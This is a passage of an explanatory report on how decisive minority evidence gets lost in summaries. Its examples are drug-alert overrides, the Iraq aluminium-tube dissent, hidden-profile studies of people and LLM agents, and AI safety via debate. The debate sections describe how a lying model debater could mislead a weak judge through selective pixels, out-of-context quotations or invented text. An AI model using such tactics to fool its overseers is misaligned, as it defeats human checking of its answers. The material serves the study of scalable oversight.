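A list of 50 flags is still far better than 1,000 unsorted reports. At half an hour each, someone could check them all in about 25 hours. But after 30 false flags in a row, the person checking may stop taking them seriously.

Hospitals have a lot of experience with this problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn about allergies, doses or drug interactions, and the doctor can usually override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46.2% to 96.2%.

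Reviewers judged many of these overrides appropriate, from 29.4% to 100% depending on the study. For allergy alerts the share was always above 60%, but for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring real dangers, that the software produces too many useless warnings, or both.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may have been higher. Even so, 7.3% is about four times the share of real flags on the regulator's list. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit and make doctors miss important alerts.

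Requiring a reason doesn't necessarily prevent this. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". Monitoring can be a good plan, but that reason is also easy to click. A reason for closing the liver flag should point to evidence that someone else can check.

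The comparison with hospitals may be too pessimistic, because prescribing alerts interrupt doctors throughout the day, while the regulator would get one list for an important decision. Still, the regulator may not read the fiftieth flag as carefully as the first.

### Keeping the list short

Sorting flags by severity is the most obvious remedy. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

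*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* considers severity tiers one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but says there is no agreed number of levels. The kidney transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* uses three levels, from life-threatening interactions to those that need monitoring. It interrupts the doctor only for certain alerts, such as those that recommend changing a dose. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends combining severity tiers with a standard rating of the evidence, much like the separate severity and confidence fields in a flag.

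If only a tenth of the false flags concerned life-threatening harms, the regulator's top tier would contain about five false flags along with the liver finding. But the liver finding would reach that tier only if the first reader recognized the harm as life-threatening. A reader who recorded it as "abnormal blood tests" would put it in a lower tier, among many other flags.

Checking flags near the source, before passing them up, also helps. A second reader could compare each flag with the full report, which is much easier than judging it from a summary at the root. If this reader keeps 90% of true flags and only 5% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first reader's, the expected number of false flags falls from 50 to about 2.5. Nearly a quarter of the remaining flags would be real. But the chance of keeping the liver flag would fall from 90% to 81%, and probably further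 if both readers were the same model. Marking doubtful flags as low priority instead of closing them would avoid that loss.

The regulator could also limit the main list to ten flags and put the rest in a log. The limit should apply only at the root, because a limit at every node would make flags compete for space again at each merge. The final summary should state how many flags are in the log and how severe the worst one is, so that the regulator doesn't assume the listed flags are the only ones.

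A limit like this depends on how well the program ranks the flags. If the program chose ten of the 51 flags at random, the liver flag would have about a 20% chance of making the list. Having someone check a random sample of the log would catch some mistakes, but if the liver flag were wrongly left off the list, a sample of ten from the 41 omitted flags would include it only about a quarter of the time.

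## Do formal dissent channels carry minority findings to decision-makers?

Some governments, worried about losing warnings, have set up formal ways for staff to disagree. Like a sticky flag, a *dissent channel* is meant to take an objection to a decision-maker without merging it into the majority account.

The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons is unusually well documented. Investigators have published enough detail to trace one dissent from the analysts who wrote it to the president's speeches. The dissent was correct and reached the highest level of government, but it seems to have made little difference there.

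### What the analysts disagreed about

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. The 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, mostly because Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The *Case Study* (2005) in the presidential WMD Commission's report found that this conclusion was wrong.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for bombs. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) agreed with Energy.

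Energy's reasons were technical. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in an Iraqi rocket, the Nasser 81, and they were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. A prototype it had built before the 1991 Gulf War could enrich uranium four to five times as fast. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 per tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 per tube for tubes made to looser tolerances.

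The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the official experts on conventional weapons, sided with the CIA and judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which Energy had published in August 2001. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "serious lapse" in 2004, and the Commission agreed. A CIA officer also suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

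After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

### Where the dissent went

The dissent appeared in every version of the estimate, but it got shorter and vaguer.

| Document or speech | What remained of the dissent |
|---|---|
| Full estimate, about 90 pages | Energy's case on pages 81 to 83 and INR's on pages 84 and 85, with shorter mentions earlier |
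| Key judgments at the front | Short statements of both departments' positions |
| One-page President's Summary | A sentence naming both departments and their view that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons |
| Public white paper | A statement that "some" specialists held this view |
| President Bush's speech of 7 October 2002 | Nothing |
| Secretary of State Powell's UN speech of 5 February 2003 | An acknowledgement that experts disagreed |

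The sentence that the WMD Commission quotes from the President's Summary gives no reasons for the dissent and doesn't mention that one of the two dissenting departments had the most nuclear expertise. Readers of the public white paper couldn't even tell who disagreed.

Other warnings in the estimate were easy to miss. On page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, the agencies admitted that they knew less about the program than they had before the Gulf War.

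Work on the white paper began before the estimate was requested, so it was not a summary of the estimate. The White House asked for the paper in May 2002, and *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) describes a draft from July, before the Senate requested the estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments. The public version may therefore have made the secret one sound more certain, which couldn't happen in a summarization tree where text only moves upward.

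### Did the readers use it?

Unnamed officials interviewed for *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) said that Bush read the one-page summary in front of the CIA's director. The White House declined to comment. The Commission quotes the same sentence from the summary, so there is little doubt that the summary included the dissent, but the claim that Bush read it depends on Waas's sources.

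Less than a week after receiving the summary, Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, without mentioning the disagreement. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said in July 2003 that nobody had told the president, the vice president or her of any doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate. But Waas reports that she and the vice president were among dozens of officials who received a memo about the dispute in January 2003.

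Powell acknowledged the disagreement in his UN speech. Rice pointed out that the intelligence arm of Powell's own department held the dissenting view. This is only one case, but it suggests that readers are more likely to use a dissent if their staff can explain it.

The Commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. A later Senate investigation examined this and concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

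A fuller account of the dissent might not have prevented the war, because the estimate also wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The tubes were much closer to decisive for the narrower judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program than for the invasion.

### Agreeing on the conclusion for incompatible reasons

The estimate attributed its nuclear judgment to "most agencies", and that majority included Energy. But the agencies in the majority disagreed about the evidence:

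| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |

If the president had trusted Energy about the tubes, because it had the nuclear experts, and the CIA about everything else, he would have reached INR's conclusion, which no other agency supported. Counting the answers in the last column doesn't show this, and a reader given a summary of only the conclusions can't work it out.

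The WMD Commission criticized the phrase "most agencies" for this reason and suggested that a plain statement of each agency's view might have exposed the conflict. It also quoted a senior official's complaint that the FBI had the same vote as the Department of Energy in these estimates, which is vote counting with agencies instead of studies.

The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but wrong that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its reasons for thinking so were weak, and included reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents.

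### Never filed, dropped or discounted

A dissent can fail because nobody files it, because someone drops it before it reaches the reader, or because the reader gives it too little weight. The Iraq case has examples of each.

Formal dissent channels can't convey an objection that an agency prefers not to raise, whatever its reason. The Department of Energy's analyst told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program. He also said that nobody had put political pressure on the department to agree.

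NGIC's analysts thought Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical weapons, but the estimate gave 100 to 500 and recorded no disagreement from NGIC. Two of the analysts accused the official in charge of deliberately leaving out their view. The Commission rejected the accusation because NGIC and the DIA, which represented it, had several chances to add a dissent and didn't take them. NGIC had emailed some edits before the main meeting, which it couldn't attend, and asked the DIA and CIA to support them. The DIA then accepted the estimate's wording. So a smaller unit's view had to go through its parent agency before anyone could record it as a dissent.

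Analysts sometimes drop a doubt before it becomes a dissent. A senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons program. Then reports arrived about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and they reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Nearly all the information about the laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty. In a summarization tree, a confident error in one branch could likewise make a correct doubt in another look mistaken.

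People may also keep quiet because dissent is bad for their careers. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons analysis center said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's analysis directorate. The center may have been no worse than the rest of the agency, or some of its critics may already have left. The Commission found that the center forced out two analysts who had pressed for corrections after the invasion. This happened too late to affect the estimate, but it probably discouraged later dissent.

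INR filed a dissent on the uranium reports, but the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that some later documents left its doubts out, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. One CIA division also spent months pointing out problems with Curveball, but nobody told Powell, who was trying hard to remove weak claims from his UN speech. Some of the people in between knew about the problems but not how much depended on Curveball, and others who knew how much depended on him said they hadn't heard about the problems.

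The dissent about the tubes reached senior officials. The CIA repeatedly told them that the agencies disagreed, but it also told them that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". This made the dissent very hard to defend, because evidence that the tubes were for rockets then counted as evidence of deception. Requiring every summary to include the dissent wouldn't fix this.

How much a fix helps depends on which of these failures is most common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people file half of their decisive objections, 90% of those reach decision-makers, and decision-makers give proper weight to half of the ones they receive. About 23% of the objections then have the effect they should. Perfect delivery would raise this only to 25%, while getting people to file every objection would raise it to 45%.

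### How three channels differ

Intelligence estimates present disagreement beside the majority view. Under the procedure the Commission describes, an agency that can't agree with the others may write its own dissent for inclusion. Intelligence Community Directive 203, revised in 2015, sets standards for all US intelligence analysis. It directs analysts to explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

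The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, is for objections to foreign policy. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, a message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, which passes copies to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The manual forbids retaliation and requires confidentiality.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, lets staff file a "differing professional opinion" about an established position. Its Management Directive 10.159 provides for an independent panel of three, including one person whom the employee chooses. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal the decision.

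| | Intelligence estimate | Dissent Channel | NRC differing opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | An agency taking part | The department's US citizen employees | Employees and contractors |
| Who must consider it | Senior officials who approve the estimate | Policy Planning Staff, with copies to the Secretary and others | The panel, then an office director or regional administrator |
| Is a reply owed? | No | Yes, normally within 30 to 60 working days | Yes, a decision that can be appealed |
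| May a later summary leave it out? | Not if it is a significant disagreement and the summary is itself intelligence analysis | No specific rule against it | No specific rule against it, though the case record remains |

Of these channels, only the estimate puts the dissent in the same document as the majority view, so a busy reader is more likely to see it. But only agencies can use it, and nobody has to answer their dissents. Directive 203 also doesn't apply to political speeches, which left out the dissent about the tubes.

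The Dissent Channel lets an individual get around an unsympathetic manager. It would have suited NGIC's analysts better than going through the DIA, though it covers policy disputes rather than estimates of chemical stockpiles. Dissenters have a right to a reply, so somebody has to deal with the message, but officials can reply courteously without changing anything.

Panel review seems most useful for technical questions like the one about the tubes. Three engineers could have compared the tubes with the Iraqi rocket fairly quickly. The closest of these arrangements to a sticky flag is the NRC's separate process for drafts, which lets employees attach their objections to a document as it goes up for approval.

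For the 1,000 drug reports, the regulator could combine these features. Anyone who read a report could file an objection, which would go up with the summary. A reviewer who hadn't written the summary would then have to answer the objection with evidence. As with flags, false alarms could make this a lot of work.

### We mostly hear about the dissenters who were right

The Iraq dissent is famous partly because events proved it correct. Few people remember analysts who wrongly objected to a sound estimate, so well-known cases make dissenters look more reliable than they are.

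Suppose staff file 200 dissents and 20 of them are right. If half of the correct dissents become famous, along with one of the 180 mistaken ones, then 10 of the 11 famous dissents are right. Someone who knew only those cases would think dissents are right 91% of the time, when the real figure is 10%.

Some dissents are never clearly proved right or wrong. In 2016, 51 State Department officials used the Dissent Channel to call for American air strikes against the Syrian government. The president didn't order the campaign they wanted, so nobody can know how it would have turned out.

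People can also draw the wrong lesson from a memorable mistake. Before the Gulf War, US agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and a dissenter who warned that it was larger would have been right. In 2002, analysts were determined not to underestimate it again, which helped persuade them that the tubes were for centrifuges. An organization that gave every lone objection the weight that the one about the tubes deserved could wrongly override a correct majority.

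A fair evaluation would start with every dissent filed in a given period, including those that were rejected and forgotten. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would judge the strength of each dissent from the evidence available at the time, then compare how decision-makers had treated the strong and weak ones. This would be difficult for the Dissent Channel, whose messages are confidential, and easier for the NRC, where employees can ask for their case files to be made public. It would still miss objections that people never filed. Experiments on group discussion can include unspoken objections, because the researchers decide who gets the decisive fact and can see whether that person mentions it.

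## Does discussion bring out evidence that only one participant holds?

Discussion often fails to bring out evidence that only one participant holds, even when everyone wants the right answer. Psychologists study this with an experiment called a *hidden profile*. They give some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member. The shared facts favour a worse option, and the best option becomes clear only when the members pool what they know.

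Suppose three reviewers are advising the regulator on whether to approve a drug for patients over 70, and each knows only part of the earlier example about the liver enzyme and the heart medicine:

| Fact | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug relieves pain well | Knows | Knows | Knows | Approval |
| Few trial patients had side effects | Knows | Knows | Knows | Approval |
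| The drug blocks a certain liver enzyme | Knows | | | Refusal, once pooled |
| Many patients over 70 take a heart medicine that only this enzyme clears | | Knows | | Refusal, once pooled |
| Too much of that heart medicine can be fatal | | | Knows | Refusal, once pooled |

Each reviewer knows two reasons to approve the drug but only one of the three facts that together count against it. The lone liver report is slightly different, because its reader would already want to refuse the drug but would still have to persuade the others.

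### The student president experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. When every member read all of the points, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, so a group could list all eight only if all four members shared theirs. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

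Discussion didn't help the groups with divided information. About 23% of their members preferred A before the discussion, and 19% did afterwards. The students knew that others might have different information, but they had to rely on memory because the researchers had taken back the descriptions before the discussion.

Lone dissenters did especially badly. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and the lone member's candidate never won. The reader of the liver report could be in the same position, but would have a stronger argument, since serious liver injury is harder to dismiss than a candidate's views on dormitory rules.

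In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they also found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. If that figure refers to odds, an 80% chance of success with full information would fall to about 33% without it.

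### Why shared facts dominate

One reason is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. With eight members, the shared fact's chance rises to 94% and the unshared fact's stays at 30%. This fits the finding that larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared information, without necessarily making better decisions.

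Shared facts also gain weight when people repeat them. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, tested repetition without group discussion. Participants rated applicants for a room in a shared flat. One had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. People who got each point once rated the better applicant at 60 out of 100 and the weaker one at 46. Others listened to a recording that repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the better one's bad points, and they rated the two about equally, at 55 and 56. Telling listeners to ignore the repetition didn't help. They rated the weaker applicant at 60 and the better one at 55. In a second experiment, the better applicant stayed ahead, but by a much smaller margin than without repetition.

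The third reason is that people argue for the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that members remember supporting facts more easily and feel expected to defend their choice. In *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that the more members had chosen the same option beforehand, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it.

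### HiddenBench

Language models have a similar problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that a bridge leads to one town and a tunnel to another, and that both towns have shelter. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. They must combine these facts to rule out both towns and choose the nearby hill.

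The researchers wrote three tasks themselves and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 drafted another 200, and the researchers kept 57 of them. A task qualified if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

The study then tested 15 models, usually in groups of three or four copies of the same model. Before discussion, each model's accuracy was between 8% and 22%. After discussion, the average was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had every fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and about 98% with full information. Models that reasoned better on their own didn't reliably produce better discussions.

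Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison isn't exact, because people chatted freely for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers, while the models took turns writing one or two sentences.

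The models failed mainly because they didn't bring out the unshared facts. Weaker models quickly agreed on an option that the shared facts supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to say that a point was new to it and to ask what else the others knew. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its information in its first message, accuracy rose to nearly the level of a fully informed agent, so the models could combine the facts once they had them.

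### Longer discussions and better ones

Li and colleagues tried several ways to improve the discussions. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Change | Number of tasks | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds of discussion instead of 15 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| Telling agents that their information may differ | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| Telling agents to share all their information | 3 | 23% | 47% |
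| Telling one of the four agents to dissent | 3 | 23% | 49% |
| Adding an agent that summarizes what the others have said | 18 | 4% | 24% |
| A short, structured exchange of facts | 18 | 4% | 80% |
| Making every agent disclose everything at the start | 18 | 4% | 93% |

The first four rows cover only three tasks, so small differences there mean little. But extra rounds clearly didn't solve the problem, while changes that brought more facts into the discussion often helped a lot. The summary-writing agent helped GPT-4.1 less, probably because it could only repeat what a participant had already said. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising accuracy from 17% to 71%.

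The structured exchange took only two rounds. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then stated the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain before voting. This is probably the most practical result for the regulator, since the exchange didn't require agents to know which facts were missing.

Discussion seemed to help less as more agents were added. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents, but by less than one point with seven. The decline wasn't steady, and the tests with five or more agents used only five tasks for each group size.

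Experiments with people also suggest that the content of a discussion matters more than its length. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that a structured procedure in which members argued for assigned options brought out more unshared facts, but also more shared ones.

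People's beliefs about the task can matter too. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups a murder mystery and told some that they had enough evidence to solve it. These groups did better than those told that the evidence was insufficient. A regulator could similarly ask reviewers to find out whether the drug causes serious harm, instead of asking for their overall opinion of it.

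Having each participant share everything they know won't work for 1,000 reports. The agents in HiddenBench had only a few facts each, so they could share them all in one message. Four reviewers who each read 250 reports would have to choose what to mention, and could leave out the liver finding for the same reasons a summarizer would.

### When may the discussion stop?

A program can also decide who speaks next and when to vote. In August 2026, *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues) introduced one that asks every agent, after each message, to estimate how likely each answer is. The program tracks how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether the latest message added evidence or repeated old points. It then either asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or asks the agent that has spoken least to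 contribute new evidence.

The simplest version follows fixed rules. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer is well ahead, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature consensus. It flags consensus as possibly premature if, early in the discussion, the leading answer has an average probability above 70% but the latest message added little evidence. In another version, a language model decides when to stop.

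Across 12 models, this rule-based version averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns and about 70% when they had all the facts but no discussion. Better models evidently don't remove the problem by themselves, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43% with turn-taking, compared with 95% with all the facts and 100% with the rules.

Part of the gain may come from other differences. The prompts told each agent which facts only it could see, information that HiddenBench normally conceals. If the turn-taking groups didn't have this information, it alone could have helped. The agents also got many chances to reconsider, while the fully informed ones answered without discussion. On a second set of tasks about group travel, even ordinary turn-taking beat full information, by 50% to 37%. Discussion must have helped there by giving models more chance to work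 through the evidence, as well as by sharing it.

Stopping early can reduce accuracy. In one test with a small model, the program picked its next step at random from those it rated acceptable. Two versions that averaged nearly ten rounds were right 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the rule-based version, which averaged about three rounds, and 63% for the version in which a model could call a vote, which averaged five. Longer discussion may help when the program keeps asking for new evidence, unlike the extra rounds in HiddenBench.

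Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. The program tries each possible next step in a separate copy of the discussion and scores the results. If the planned step scores too far below the best one, the program replaces it. The limit on this gap comes from earlier discussions, and in any given round the planned step should fall within it at least as often as the designers specify. But the score measures how the discussion is going, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the final answer is right or that it is safe to stop.

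### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they think of it. Assigning one is easier than finding someone who really disagrees, but it seems to work less well. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported that a person who really disagreed was better at getting groups to think of new solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

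In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported their favourite option. In 2006, they tested 135 three-person groups on a hidden profile. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong option hardly ever found the right one. Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer, and it helped more when someone did. But disagreement doesn't always help. Stasser and Titus had expected a similar benefit from giving members conflicting information and didn't find it.

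Assigned dissent had mixed effects on language models too. It roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three HiddenBench tasks, as the table shows, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Gemini had already been sharing information well, and Li and colleagues suggest that the opposition disrupted this. In *Consilience*, removing the instruction to challenge the leading answer lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average, while removing the two instructions that draw evidence from quiet agents lowered it by 4.6 and 3.8 points. These differences are small, since one task out of 65 equals 1.5 points, but they suggest that asking for facts is more useful than asking for opposition.

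This makes sense for the liver finding. A devil's advocate who hasn't read the report might make the group more careful by arguing that the trials were too short, but only someone who has read it could tell the group that 30 people in a large trial had serious liver injury. The regulator should therefore find out who disagrees, and why, before appointing a devil's advocate.

### What a summarization tree lacks

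In a discussion, reviewers can ask one another whether any of their reports mentioned the liver. The reviewer who read the liver report is also present when the group writes its conclusion, and can object if it omits the injury. A node in the regulator's tree receives ten finished summaries and can't ask their writers what they left out. The model that read the original report has no further part, so it can't object if a later summary omits the injury.

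The regulator could restore some of this by letting upper nodes send questions to models that can still read the reports. A general question, such as "What is the most serious harm you left out?", wouldn't require anyone to suspect liver injury first. But if every first-layer summarizer had to reread its ten reports to answer, each round of questions would mean rereading all 1,000 reports.

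## Can adversarial debate bring one decisive source before a judge?

In a debate, a model that has read the liver report can quote it directly to the regulator. The quotation doesn't pass through a merge, so no summarizer can cut it. There must also be an incentive to bring the report up, which a cooperative discussion often doesn't provide. Debate provides one by setting two sides against each other, so that one side loses if it doesn't mention the report.

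### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. The rules are short:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
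4. One agent's win is the other's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

The paper also covers questions that involve too much material for the judge to look at, such as one about the whole internet. The agents may then reveal small pieces of the material. This suits the 1,000 reports well, as long as the agents can't fake the pieces.

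A debate can stay short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose one debater recommends approving the drug and the other replies with the liver trial. The first debater has to answer that point, perhaps by showing that the laboratory mixed up its samples, because switching to a different argument counts as conceding. The judge therefore only has to understand one dispute about one trial and can ignore most of the other 999 reports.

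### Recognizing a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few of its bright pixels. Two agents could see the whole image. The honest agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each to the judge. The honest agent got credit for an image only if it could win against all nine wrong digits.

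| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge was far more accurate when the debaters chose the pixels, and with four pixels, most of the gain came from making the liar commit to an answer in advance. A regulator should likewise make each side state its conclusion before quoting reports.

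This was close to an ideal case. The agents could consult the judge as often as they liked, and they tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The pixels were always genuine, so a dishonest agent could mislead the judge only by choosing them selectively.

### What the complexity result means

There is also a mathematical argument for debate, in which the judge is modeled as a computer program whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

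Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If one agent supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. If two agents debate as well as possible, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long the calculation took.

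The answer to such a question is yes if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Here *q* is the question, the *x*s are the agents' statements in order, and *H* is the judge, which outputs 1 for yes. The formula means that the first agent can find an opening statement such that, whatever the second agent replies, the first can find another statement, and so on until the judge accepts. The judge reads only one debate, even though the number of possible debates may be enormous.

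Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers, and the same method works for the drug reports. Suppose one debater claims that 400 of the 1,000 reports tested patients' livers after at least a year, and the other knows the number is much lower. The first must give separate counts for reports 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, so the second debater picks a half with a wrong count and asks the first to split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single report, and the judge opens it. Until then, the judge only has to check that the counts add up.

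The theorem assumes that both agents always find their best move, however much computing that takes. A real debater who has never noticed the liver report can't quote it. The theorem also assumes that the judge carries out a fixed procedure perfectly, while a human judge may be biased or tired. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. It suggests that a judge who reads very little need not be the limiting factor, but someone still has to test whether real debaters are good enough.

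### Quoting a text that the judge can't see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the experiment closest to the regulator's problem. They used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

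The debaters could quote from the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked those that matched as verified, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, Khan and colleagues tested "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and takes questions from the judge.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
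|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. More persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This suggests that persuasion does more to help a judge find the truth when the other side can respond.

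When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. That debater could read the whole story. If the drug reports average 10,000 tokens each, a debater would have to choose quotations from over 1,400 times as much text as the story.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. Even with exact matching, a debater could mislead the judge by quoting "liver tests were normal" from a sentence that continues "during the first six weeks". The judge should therefore be able to follow a provenance pointer to the surrounding passage.

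*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was a broader study and less favourable to debate. It covered nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison with a judge who gets no help matters more.

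In that comparison, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it gave a small advantage or none. Letting the judge read the article directly worked better than debate.

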